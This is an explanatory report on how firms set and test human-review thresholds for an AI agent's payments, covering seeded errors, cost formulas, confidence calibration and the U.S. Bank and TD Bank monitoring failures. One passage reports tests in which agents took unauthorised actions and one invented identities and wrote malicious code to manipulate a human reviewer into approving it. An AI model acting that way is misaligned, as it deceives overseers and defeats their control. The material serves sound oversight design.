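Many approval screens require reviewers to give a reason for refusing but not for approving, so approving is quicker. Requiring a reason for both removes that bias. In experiments on simulated flight tasks published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Requiring reviewers to justify approvals might also reduce these errors, provided that the rule covers only payments with a discrepancy to explain.

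Firms can also keep some cases for people to decide alone, so that their skills don't fade. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. In payments, a clerk might prepare 1 invoice in 50 from scratch. These cases also give the firm a comparison group. The Joint Research Centre could tell that AI advice was adding nothing only because a third of the professionals in its study had worked without any. Large or urgent cases are poor choices for this practice. If people decide no better than chance, practice without feedback won't help them.

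### A seeded-error test

Seeded errors are the most useful of the remedies, because they also measure whether the others work. A seeded error is a known wrong case that the firm places in a reviewer's queue. Airport security has long similarly projected images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. Seeding also makes errors less rare. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again.

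Suppose a firm wants to know how well its finance manager checks the AI agent's payments. Someone outside the agent's team copies 40 past payments, introduces an error into each and spreads the copies over a month among 2,000 real payments. The manager knows the firm runs such tests, but not which payments are false. Separate software holds the list of false payments and stops them at release, so that the test doesn't send real money to a wrong account.

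She catches 28 of the 40, a catch rate of 70%. With so few cases, her true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n the number of seeded cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.7 and n = 40, it runs from about 55% to 82%. If the agent makes 100 similar errors in a year, the firm should expect about 30 to get past her, but anything from 18 to 45 would be consistent with the test. When the firm sets the agent's payment limits, it should plan for the 45.

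The range also limits what the firm can learn from repeating the test. If she catches 33 of 40 after the firm caps her workload, the five extra catches could easily be luck. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either side would take more than 300 seeded cases, which is realistic for a team over a year but not for one manager in a month. Splitting 40 cases among ten checkers gives each four, which is far too few to rank them.

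The firm should copy the planted errors from mistakes that the agent has really made and frauds that it or similar firms have suffered. Obvious errors, such as an invoice for £1 million from a stationery shop, will make the manager look better than she is. If 20 of the 2,000 real payments are wrong, adding 40 false ones triples the share of errors in her queue, from 1% to about 3%. Her catch rate may rise because errors are more common, then drop back if the firm stops planting them after the test. It is better to plant a few every week permanently and tell her soon afterwards whether she caught each one. The bankers and recruiters whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed had complained that they lacked this kind of feedback. The firm should also count the real payments she wrongly refuses over the same period, in case she has started rejecting anything slightly unusual.

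A reviewer's overall catch rate can hide a low rate for the most harmful errors. If 14 of the seeded cases had a wrong amount, 13 were duplicates and 13 had a fraudster's bank account, she could catch all 14 wrong amounts, 10 duplicates and only 4 false accounts and still have an overall rate of 70%. Her rate for false accounts would be about 31%, with a range from 13% to 58%. Even at the top of that range, she would miss about two in five of the errors most likely to lose the firm its money for good. An automatic comparison with the supplier record and a call to the supplier could fix that, but more careful reading is unlikely to.

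## Setting the threshold that sends an action to a person

The finance manager who caught 70% of the seeded errors can check only a limited number of payments a day. Under exception review, the firm has to choose which triggers send a payment to her and set a threshold for each. If the thresholds are too low, she spends her day on harmless payments, but raising them too far lets wrong payments go out without her seeing them.

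### Kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Any payment over £10,000 | Large single losses, whatever the cause | Small wrong payments, however many there are |
| New payee or product | The first payment to a supplier, or the first currency order | Invented suppliers, and tasks on which the agent has no record | Errors with established payees, such as duplicates |
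| Policy rule | Bank details changed in the past month | Risks that somebody has thought of and written down | Risks that nobody anticipated |
| Model score | An estimated 2% chance of fraud | Odd combinations that no single rule covers | Frauds unlike those in the model's training data |
| Disagreement between sources | The invoice and the supplier record show different accounts | Misreadings and forgeries that affect only one source | Errors that both sources share |
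| Random selection | 1 in 200 of the payments that nothing else flagged | A few errors of every kind, including unforeseen ones | Nearly all the errors, because it picks so few payments |

Most firms would combine several triggers and send a payment to a person if any one applies. PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, which draws on interviews at four payments companies, lists payment size, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information among the factors that help determine when a person intervenes. These companies sell payment systems, so their views show what the industry considers sensible but not whether it works.

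Random selection differs from the other triggers because its main purpose is to estimate how many errors go undetected. The other triggers should send a payment to a person only if the review is likely to save more than it costs.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action runs, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the firm expects to lose p × L. With a review, it pays c and still loses L whenever the reviewer misses an error, so the expected cost is c + p × L × (1 − d). The review is cheaper when

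p × L × d > c

or, equivalently, when p is greater than c / (L × d).

*LLM Performance Predictors: Learning When to Escalate in Hybrid Human-AI Moderation Systems* (2026) addresses a problem much like this one and calculates the cost of review as the reviewer's time multiplied by their hourly rate. If a held payment takes 12 minutes to review and the reviewer costs £30 an hour, c is £6. With d at 0.7, the thresholds are as follows.

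| Loss if the payment is wrong | Review if the chance of error is above | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | 4.3% | 1 in 23 |
| £5,000 | 0.17% | 1 in 580 |
| £500,000 | 0.0017% | 1 in 58,000 |

A £6 review isn't worth its cost when the loss would be below about £8.60, even if the payment is certainly wrong, unless the same error is likely to recur.

L often differs from the amount of the payment. An established supplier that receives £5,000 by mistake will usually return it or credit it against the next invoice. If the firm expects to lose only £500 after recoveries, the threshold rises from 0.17% to 1.7%. But L should also include losses to customers, and a firm that could not survive a £500,000 loss should count it as more than £500,000. The cost of review should include the delay and the good payments that the reviewer wrongly refuses. If she refuses 1 good payment in 100 and each refusal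 costs £50 to sort out, that adds about 50p to every review.

Under the formula, a review is also worth less when the reviewer catches fewer errors. In the seeded-error test, the manager caught only about 31% of false bank accounts. For a £5,000 payment with a 5% chance of going to a false account, her review saves about £78 on average and costs £6. If a phone call to the supplier raised the catch rate to 90% and the cost to £9, the review would save £225 on average. A low d is therefore a reason to improve the review before deciding that it isn't worth doing.

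The idea behind the formula comes from pattern recognition. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a system that classifies things, such as printed characters, should decline to answer. If an error costs 1 and declining costs c, the system should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is at least c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2, in which the system answers only when its chance of being right is above 80%.

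*Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. An agent should pass a task to a person when its chance of being wrong is above the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of an error. This is the formula above with d = 1, which assumes that the person always gets the answer right. For a £200 payment, that assumption would lower the threshold from 4.3% to 3%.

### Why one fixed amount or score is a poor rule

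Suppose one firm reviews every payment of £10,000 or more, and another reviews every payment with at least a 1% chance of being wrong. The table applies both rules and the formula to four payments, assuming that the whole amount is lost if a payment is wrong.

| Payment | Chance of error | Expected saving from review | Worth £6? | Fixed amount (£10,000) | Fixed score (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
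| £200 refund to a new payee | 2% | £2.80 | No | Not reviewed | Reviewed |
| £5,000 to a supplier with new bank details | 3% | £105 | Yes | Not reviewed | Reviewed |
| £18,400 to a supplier whose details match | 0.02% | £2.58 | No | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
| £500,000 for new machinery | 0.1% | £350 | Yes | Reviewed | Not reviewed |

Each rule gets two of the four payments wrong. The fixed-amount rule sends the routine £18,400 payment to review unnecessarily and misses the one with new bank details. The fixed-score rule sends the refund to review unnecessarily and misses the £500,000 payment, which is the more expensive mistake. Moving either threshold won't fix this, because the expected saving depends on both the amount and the chance of error.

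Ideally, software would calculate the expected saving from review for every payment. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of review also varies by case, which would suit a firm where some checks take two minutes and others need a lawyer.

A firm without reliable scores can get much of the benefit by setting a different review threshold for each kind of payment. If 1 in 500 ordinary payments is wrong, review is worthwhile above about £4,300. If 1 in 20 payments with changed bank details is wrong, it is worthwhile above about £170.

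For very large payments, a fixed amount works well as the threshold. To justify releasing £500,000 without review, a firm would have to show that fewer than 1 such payment in 58,000 is wrong. Even if none were wrong, it would need a record of about 175,000 similar payments to be 95% confident of that. At forty payments a week, that record would take 84 years to build, so it makes more sense to review every payment of this size.

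### Whether scores match real error rates

A score from a fraud model or an AI agent can be used as p in the formula only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 2 in 100 of the payments with a 2% score turn out to be wrong. Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), later researchers showed that his rule performs badly when the estimates are far from the true values.

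The cut-off falls from 4.3% for a £200 payment to 0.17% for a £5,000 payment, so the scores have to be accurate over a wide range, including very low probabilities, where a firm has few errors to check them against. With a single cut-off, a firm would only need to know which side of it each payment falls on.

AI agents' stated confidence in their own work has mostly been poorly calibrated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents built on three leading models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. They then asked agents built on the same models to review the results and estimate the chance that each was correct.

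| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewing agents gave 72% of the failed attempts a confidence of at least 70%. A firm that sent a person only the work rated below 70% would have let all of those through. When Kaddour and colleagues told the agents to look for bugs, instead of asking them whether the work was correct, the share fell to 45% and the cost per task roughly doubled.

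Developers have since replaced all three models, and the programming tasks were much harder than reading an invoice. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. An agent with the same pattern would escalate too many routine invoices and too few unusual ones, and lowering all its confidence scores by the same amount would not correct both errors.

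Small models, which a bank might prefer because it can run them on its own computers, can be worse at judging whether they are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The probabilities a model calculates while generating its answer predicted whether the answer was right substantially better than its stated confidence did.

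Firms can correct overconfident scores by comparing them with actual outcomes. If payments with a stated 1% chance of error are wrong 4% of the time, the software can treat 1% as 4%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this kind of correction reduced the typical gap between stated and actual success rates from 42 percentage points to 1. But it doesn't make the scores better at separating good work from bad, because it leaves their order unchanged. Before the correction, a success had only a 58% chance of getting a higher confidence score than a failure, compared with 50% for guessing. Even perfectly calibrated scores can fail to distinguish between payments. If 1% of an agent's payments are wrong and it gives every payment a 1% chance of error, the firm is back to using a fixed payment amount as the threshold for review.

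Researchers differ on how well agents' confidence separates good work from bad. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently too high under three methods, but describes the scores as useful for ranking. A firm can settle this for its own agent by scoring a few thousand past payments whose outcomes it knows, then checking how many of the wrong ones would have reached a person.

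Training may help agents predict their own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding agents for confidence that matched how their tasks turned out, which produced a usable early warning in two simulated text environments. The agents learned which tasks they tended to fail, but not which particular attempts had gone wrong. A payments agent trained this way might learn that handwritten invoices are difficult but not notice when it has misread one. The main tests used a fairly small model, and results were inconclusive on WebShop, a simulated online shop that was the closest test to payments.

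### Why the agent should not be the only judge

A firm that only tells its agent to ask a person when unsure is relying on the model's own threshold. *Act or Escalate?* measures this threshold as the accuracy at which a model escalates half of its cases. If that accuracy is 80%, the agent behaves as though an error cost only five times as much as a review, or £30 when a review costs £6. For a £5,000 payment, it should ask whenever its accuracy is below about 99.9%.

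An agent is also poorly placed to doubt a payment it has already prepared. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* attributes some of the overconfidence to agents' tendency to justify actions they have committed to. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, an agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the work needed a technical name that was hard to find. The reviewing agent, which had seen a plausible-looking solution, estimated 82%, but the solution failed. Across all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better, though the differences could be due to chance.

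Agreement between models is a poor reason to skip human review, because models tend to share errors. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models for predictions before the work began, the models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

An agent deceived by a forged invoice will probably also judge the payment safe. Agents may also act to avoid a refusal. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions over 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve the code. The tests caused no real harm, but they are a reason not to let an agent choose which of its actions a person sees.

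The agent's uncertainty can still be a useful reason to add a payment to the review queue, but the agent should not be able to remove a payment that another trigger has put there.

### Payments split to stay under a limit

Suppose a fraudster has persuaded the agent to accept a false supplier, and 0.5% of suppliers like this one are false. Reviewing a single £5,000 payment would save £17.50 on average, so the formula sends it to a person. If the fraudster sends ten £500 invoices instead, reviewing each one seems to save only £1.75, so the agent pays all ten without review.

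The mistake is in L. All ten payments depend on the same judgement that the supplier is genuine, so the first review protects the full £5,000 and any later payments. For the same reason, it can be worth reviewing a new supplier even if its first invoice is for £50.

To catch split payments, a firm needs cumulative limits, which apply to the total of several payments. A workable version would do the following:

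1. Add up payments by destination account, since a fraudster can use several supplier names with one account.
2. Use a rolling period, such as the past 30 days. With calendar months, someone can pay half on the 31st and half on the 1st.
3. Count payments by all the firm's agents together, including any temporary agents that they create, so that passing work to another agent doesn't start a new total.
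4. Add each payment to the total as soon as the agent requests it. Otherwise two payments requested at the same moment could each fit under the limit.
5. Show the reviewer all the payments that make up the total, because the tenth £500 invoice looks harmless by itself.

A fraudster with ten accounts could still stay under the limit for each one, so the firm also needs a limit on total payments to new accounts. Each limit is roughly the amount the firm is prepared to lose before a person reviews the payments. Regular suppliers need higher limits based on their contracts, because a supplier that delivers £3,000 of cardboard a week would otherwise trigger a £10,000 limit every month.

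The payment system itself has to enforce these limits. SC Media warns about order limits that appear on a user's screen but the server does not enforce. An agent that sends instructions straight to the server would bypass them.

Stephen T, an individual who responded to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, points out that activity can look low-risk to every institution involved and still be high-risk in aggregate. He offers no data, but the point follows because each firm sees only its own payments and so can't add up the total.

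### Thresholds set to fit the number of staff

Human review is expensive compared with running an agent. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times by a technology vendor's executive, cites a McKinsey finding that oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. A manager who needs to cut costs will therefore be tempted to raise the threshold until the staff can handle the queue. US authorities have penalised banks for doing this with money-laundering alerts.

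Suppose 100 payments a day meet the formula's test, but the reviewers have time for only 60. Raising the threshold until only 60 qualify makes the queue look fully staffed and hides the 40 payments that go unreviewed. If reviewing each of those would save £25 on average, the firm loses £1,000 a day to avoid £240 of review costs. Adding one reviewer for eight hours a day would save the firm about £190,000 a year after review costs.

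The firm should instead keep the threshold where the formula puts it and report the shortfall in review capacity. Reviewers can take the payments with the largest expected savings first, while the others wait or the agent slows down. If the firm decides to release the remaining payments unreviewed, a senior manager should accept the expected loss in writing. Staffing can legitimately influence that decision, but whoever makes it needs to know the expected loss.

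Stephen T suggests that attackers could also fill the review queue with harmless-looking requests until reviewers approve by reflex. A sudden rise in flagged payments is therefore a reason to find out who is causing it before raising the threshold.

### Thresholds left unchanged after something else changes

A threshold can become wrong without anyone changing it. Suppose 0.1% of the payments an agent scores as low-risk are wrong. Releasing a £5,000 payment from this group without review is reasonable, because the threshold for that amount is 0.17%. The vendor then updates the model, and 0.6% of the payments with the same scores are wrong. Each £5,000 payment in the group is now worth reviewing, but the manager sees no change on screen because the number of flags is the same.

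The firm may not know about the update. The Financial Stability Board's June draft warns that vendors may change the models behind their systems without adequate notice. Further training can also make a model's confidence less reliable. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites research showing that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used to make models better at tasks.

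*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search, which return unreliable information, made agents systematically overconfident. If a firm lets its payments agent look up suppliers online, the agent's confidence scores might therefore rise without becoming more accurate.

Customers and suppliers also change. A manufacturer that starts buying from abroad will receive invoices in unfamiliar formats, and the agent may misread more of them. Inflation gradually pushes ordinary invoices over a fixed review threshold, which fills the queue with payments that nobody meant to check.

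Firms can require vendors to notify them of model updates and, where possible, can keep using a fixed version until they have tested the new one. To test it, a firm should run the new version on past payments with known outcomes and compare its scores with the actual error rates. Until the test is complete, the firm should have people review more payments. It should do the same after adding a tool, making a major change to the agent's instructions or entering a new market. Each threshold should also have an expiry date, after which a stricter threshold applies unless someone renews the old one.

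### Approving and recording a change

Raising a threshold exempts a whole class of payments from review, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as a large payment. The agent's owner may propose a change, but two people outside the owner's team must approve it. They could come from the risk department and from finance, which bears the losses. The head of the review team should comment on the workload but not have the deciding vote. The Financial Stability Board's draft supports this separation. It says that risk management and testing should be independent of development teams, and that staff who did not design an AI system should monitor it after deployment.

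If an AI agent proposes a change to the threshold, people should still approve it, as the fraud team does at the bank whose agent writes card-fraud rules. This takes much less time than approving individual payments, because thresholds change far less often.

Lowering a threshold can be quicker than raising one. If a reviewer spots a new fraud at 5pm, one authorised person should be able to send more payments to review immediately, and a second can confirm the change the next day. For actions that are risky to delay, such as hedges, both people should approve any change, up or down, before it takes effect.

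The approvers need to know how the change would have affected past payments. Suppose the owner wants to raise the threshold for established suppliers from £5,000 to £8,000. Last quarter, the firm spent £7,200 reviewing 1,200 payments between those amounts. The reviewers stopped two wrong payments, which together would have lost the firm £13,000. On those figures, the firm should keep the threshold at £5,000. But two errors are too few to be sure, since there could easily be none or five next quarter. The approvers might therefore ask for a full year's figures before deciding.

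They should agree in advance what result would justify the change. Otherwise, someone who has already seen that an £8,000 threshold would clear the backlog will find it easy to think of reasons for choosing it. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board similarly says it generally prefers setting thresholds for AI performance beforehand to deciding afterwards what counts as adequate.

The record of the change should contain:

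1. The old and new thresholds, the payments they cover, and the dates on which the new one starts and expires.
2. The people who proposed and approved it, and their reasons, including any shortage of staff.
3. The estimates of p, L, d and c, and where each came from.
4. The test on past payments, with the number and value that would no longer go to a person and the known errors among them.
5. The versions of the model, its instructions and its tools at the time of the test.
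6. The result that would make the firm reverse the change, such as two wrong payments in a month between £5,000 and £8,000.

The payment system should also store the threshold that applied to each payment when it went out. If someone discovers a wrong payment of £7,000 six months later, an investigator can tell whether the software failed to flag it or the firm's threshold didn't require anyone to review it.

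## How a bad threshold hides errors, and how to find them

Suppose an AI agent makes 100,000 supplier payments, of which 500 are wrong. The firm's thresholds flag 5,000 payments for review, including 200 of the wrong ones. Reviewers catch 180 of the 200 and miss 20. The other 300 wrong payments go out unreviewed.

The monthly report to management covers only the 5,000 payments that people reviewed, so it shows a catch rate of 90%. The true rate is 36%, because the agent made 500 errors and the firm stopped 180. Better reviewers could have stopped at most 20 of the 320 wrong payments that left the firm, because the threshold let the other 300 through without review.

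### Why the queue looks healthy

A firm can measure its reviewers' accuracy well with seeded errors or a second review. But results from the queue don't show how many errors are in the 95,000 payments outside it. The table keeps the queue the same and changes only the number of errors outside it.

| Hidden errors | Total errors | Share of flagged errors caught | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
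| 0 | 200 | 90% | 90% |
| 300 | 500 | 90% | 36% |
| 3,000 | 3,200 | 90% | 5.6% |

Management would receive the same report in all three cases.

A worse threshold can make the report look better. Suppose the firm raises its thresholds until they flag only 2,000 payments, with 150 errors among them, and reviewers catch 135. The share of reviews that find an error rises from 3.6% to 6.75%, the catch rate stays at 90%, and the review team costs much less. But the share of all errors that the firm stops falls from 36% to 27%.

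Testing a new threshold on past payments won't reveal the hidden errors either, because the test counts payments with undiscovered errors as correct. The firm then underestimates the chance of error for the payments that nobody reviews.

### When the AI system is confidently and consistently wrong

Some suppliers send a pro forma invoice, a preliminary document showing what they will charge, before the real one. Suppose the agent always mistakes the pro forma for a real invoice and pays both. The two have different document numbers, so the rule against duplicates doesn't flag them. The supplier is genuine, the account matches the supplier record, the amount is under the limit, and the agent reports 99% confidence.

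If the agent made this mistake only sometimes, or with varying confidence, a few cases would probably reach a reviewer, who could then search for others like them. If 300 unrelated errors each had a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, about 15 would cross it, and at least one almost certainly would. But if all 300 come from the same misreading and get the same score, either they all cross the threshold or none does. Running the agent twice and comparing the answers won't help, since it gives the same wrong answer both times. And if the firm trains a fraud model on its own records, the model will learn to treat payments like these as legitimate.

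Ordinary software can fail this way too. TD Bank, the US arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, discovered in July 2023 that its systems had recorded some international transfers as domestic. The previous month, about 7% of outgoing international wires had "US" in the country field instead of their real destination, according to the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces the main anti-money-laundering law. The bank's rules therefore missed wires to high-risk countries. The bank thought the fault might have existed for ten years.

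### U.S. Bank's alert caps

US banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN. From 2004, U.S. Bank used software called SearchSpace to find them. The software raised alerts, investigators reviewed them, and the bank filed a suspicious activity report if it could not explain what they found. Two official documents describe what went wrong: FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) and a statement of facts that the bank's parent, U.S. Bancorp, agreed with the Department of Justice in a deal to defer prosecution.

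One part of SearchSpace scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's advice, U.S. Bank set it to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, rather than an alert for everything above a chosen level of risk. Even though the bank was growing, it cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009. It also ran 22 rules and capped alerts from the six that produced the most. In June 2013 a report on wire transfers listed more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

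Once an account had triggered an alert under these rules, another setting blocked new ones for 90 days, however suspicious the account's later activity. A limited review of three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating.

From at least 2007, U.S. Bank investigators looked for what several rules were missing by reviewing samples of transactions that fell just below their thresholds. By October 2009 they had tested 47 that year and filed reports on 17. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer put this at 26% in a memo, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. If the sample was random, the true rate was probably between 24% and 50%, so 47 cases were enough to reveal a problem this large. In November 2011 an employee reported average rates of 30% to 80% for the four rules the bank was testing.

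The staff who set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank had only about 30 investigators. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. The reason given in the minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway. That claim was based on a small sample in which fewer than half had crossed it, and it ignored the delay before they did. The Department of Justice found that the bank stopped mainly because the tests kept turning up suspicious activity it lacked the staff to investigate. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because the bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), might ask to see them.

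A new OCC examiner began asking about the alerts in 2014. The bank later re-examined six months of transactions without the old limits. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 reports covering $719 million. Some of the reports resulted from other monitoring gaps, such as unmonitored Western Union transfers. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late reports, covering more than $318 million, to suppressed alerts.

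U.S. Bancorp (2018) put the total cost of settling with the authorities at $613 million. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. The bank had put off having its software independently checked, which an employee expected to cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

### What TD Bank left unmonitored

TD Bank's problem was more basic, because most of its transactions never went through its monitoring software. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted when it pleaded guilty in October 2024, says that between January 2018 and April 2024 the software did not monitor 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value. That was 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, only some of them low-risk. They included most cheques and all domestic payments through the automated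 clearing house (ACH), the network US banks use for wages and bills.

In 2012, staff proposed monitoring domestic ACH payments, and an executive refused. Another employee tried in 2019 and 2020, also without success. According to FinCEN, later internal reviews wrongly listed ACH payments as covered because the software monitored the small share that were international. Nobody had tested which payments the software received. TD Bank neither admits nor denies the findings in FinCEN's order that go beyond its plea agreements.

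TD executives knew about a case against another bank, which, judging by its date and details, must be U.S. Bank. One executive assured an oversight committee that TD, unlike that bank, looked below each threshold for activity it should have reported. But between 2018 and 2022, TD tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 rules. It had a policy of keeping budgets flat from year to year, and it cut or postponed improvements to save money.

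Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts. One man sometimes deposited over $1 million in cash in a day. Around 2011, TD had switched off several rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, but left them off until late 2022. The Department of Justice put the combined penalties at about $3 billion.

### What carries over to AI agents

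Both cases concern systems for detecting money laundering. Neither system was an AI agent or made payments. Most of their alerts were exceptions raised after the fact, which led to a report to the authorities rather than a stopped payment. A suspicious activity report also doesn't prove a crime, whereas a payment to a supplier is either correct or not. A firm therefore can't use the rates at U.S. Bank to work out how many errors its own agent's thresholds miss.

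The cases show how a firm can end up with a threshold that suits its staffing, and why it might stop a test that keeps giving unwelcome results. Firms using AI agents face the same temptation. TD's experience also shows that a firm has to know which payments reach its monitoring software before it worries about setting thresholds.

The OCC (2026) says the latest model risk guidance for US banks sets no enforceable standards and does not cover generative or agentic AI. Firms therefore mostly have to design these tests themselves.

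### Signs that a threshold is failing

A firm can look for warning signs in records it already has.

1. The number of flags stays the same while the payments change. In February 2013, after a new officer ordered U.S. Bank to lift one of its caps, staff replaced it with a fixed score chosen to give about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then stayed between 380 and 610. The setting looked like a risk threshold but worked much like the old cap.
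2. A rule almost never flags anything. TD monitored Zelle, a service for sending money to other people, with rules designed for wire transfers. They flagged only personal accounts that received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days. But TD limited personal Zelle transfers to $10,000 in 30 days, so a customer could hardly ever trigger an alert.
3. Every change reduces the number of flags. TD removed at least nine rules and, by the Department of Justice's account, added none between 2014 and late 2022.
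4. The flagged and unflagged payments don't add up to the total on the bank statement. Some payments are then bypassing the software.
5. Payments just below the threshold are wrong about as often as those just above it.
6. Most of the wrong payments that outsiders report had no flag. In the opening example, 300 of the 320 wrong payments that went out had none. If most of them had passed a reviewer, the firm would have a reviewing problem instead.

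Some of these signs can be harmless. A steady number of flags may just mean steady business, and a rule for a rare fraud should rarely flag anything. To find out how many errors its thresholds hide, a firm has to check some of the payments they let through.

### Below-threshold sampling, step by step

1. Define the unflagged population. The firm should start with every payment on its bank statements and remove those that a person reviewed. If it starts with the monitoring software's list, it will leave out any payments the software never received. In the example, 95,000 payments remain.
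2. Draw the sample at random. Software outside the agent should choose the payments after the agent has submitted them, so that neither the agent nor its owner can treat them differently. Every unflagged payment needs a chance of selection, including those the agent was most confident about.
3. Add strata, which are groups that the firm samples separately. Large payments and new kinds of payment need their own groups, because a simple random sample will contain very few of them.
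4. Check each payment against original sources. The checker relies on the kinds of independent evidence described earlier and looks at the agent's summary and score last. Someone who reads the invoice itself has a good chance of noticing the words "pro forma" at the top.
5. Estimate the error rate, with an interval. A sample of 1,000 that contains three errors suggests a rate of 0.3%, or 285 hidden errors. By the Wilson formula used earlier for seeded errors, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 830.
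6. Act on the result. The firm should look for what the errors have in common, search all its payments for the same feature, recover what it can and then change the rule or the agent.

U.S. Bank, by contrast, tested only transactions close to the threshold. That is a good way to decide whether to lower a threshold slightly, but it would miss the pro forma invoices, which the agent scored as very safe, far from the threshold.

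The range in step 5 is wide but still useful. If 100 errors are hidden, the firm in the example is stopping 60% of all errors, and if 830 are hidden, it is stopping 17%. Both figures are far below the 90% in the monthly report.

If the firm samples some groups more heavily than others, it has to weight the results. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged payments go to overseas suppliers, a new business for the firm, and 90,000 go to domestic ones. It checks 400 overseas payments and finds 10 errors, then checks 600 domestic payments and finds one. The estimate is

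5,000 × 10/400 + 90,000 × 1/600 = 125 + 150 = 275 hidden errors.

Treating all 1,000 as a single random sample would give 11 errors in 1,000, or 1,045 in total, nearly four times too many. Keeping the groups separate also shows where to look. About 2.5% of the overseas payments are wrong, and the agent probably handles most of its pro forma invoices there.

Before it starts the tests, the firm should decide what result would make it act, as it should before changing a threshold. It should also decide who will pay for the extra reviews. Someone who does not manage the review budget should receive the results, and only that person should be able to end the tests. Some staff at U.S. Bank understood the results and wanted to act on them, but they had no power to hire investigators.

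### What a sample with no errors proves

Finding no errors in 300 unflagged payments is only weak evidence that a firm's threshold works. Under the rule of three, if a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For a random sample of 300 payments, that is about 1%.

The rule estimates the highest error rate p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean sample. Each payment is correct with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients. Some calculators, and the University of York's explanation of the same problem,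 use a two-sided interval, which gives a higher limit of about 3.7/n.

In the example, 300 of the 95,000 unflagged payments (about 0.32%) are wrong. The last column shows how often a sample would miss all of them.

| Sample size | Highest plausible error rate if the sample is clean | Hidden errors at that rate | Chance of a clean sample in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 950 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 285 | 4% |
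| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95 | Less than 0.01% |

A firm that checks 300 payments therefore has a 39% chance of finding none of the 300 errors. If it checks 1,000, the chance falls to 4%. A firm that found no errors in 1,000 payments would conclude with 95% confidence that it had at most 285, when it really has 300. A limit set at 95% confidence will be too low up to 1 time in 20.

The calculation assumes that checkers notice every error in the sample. They miss some, especially when errors are rare, so the firm should plant a few known errors to measure how many they catch. If they catch only 70%, a clean sample of 1,000 supports an upper limit on the error rate of about 0.43% rather than 0.3%.

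Sampling is also unlikely to catch a single disastrous payment. If one of the 95,000 payments sends £2 million to the wrong account, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including it. Payments of that size need individual review, and sampling is better suited to errors that recur.

### Evidence from outside the queue

Suppliers, banks and the firm's own accountants will find some hidden errors without any sampling. The delays below are typical patterns, not measurements.

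| Evidence | What it can reveal | Usual delay | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned payments | Closed or non-existent accounts | A few days | Payments to a real account that belongs to the wrong person |
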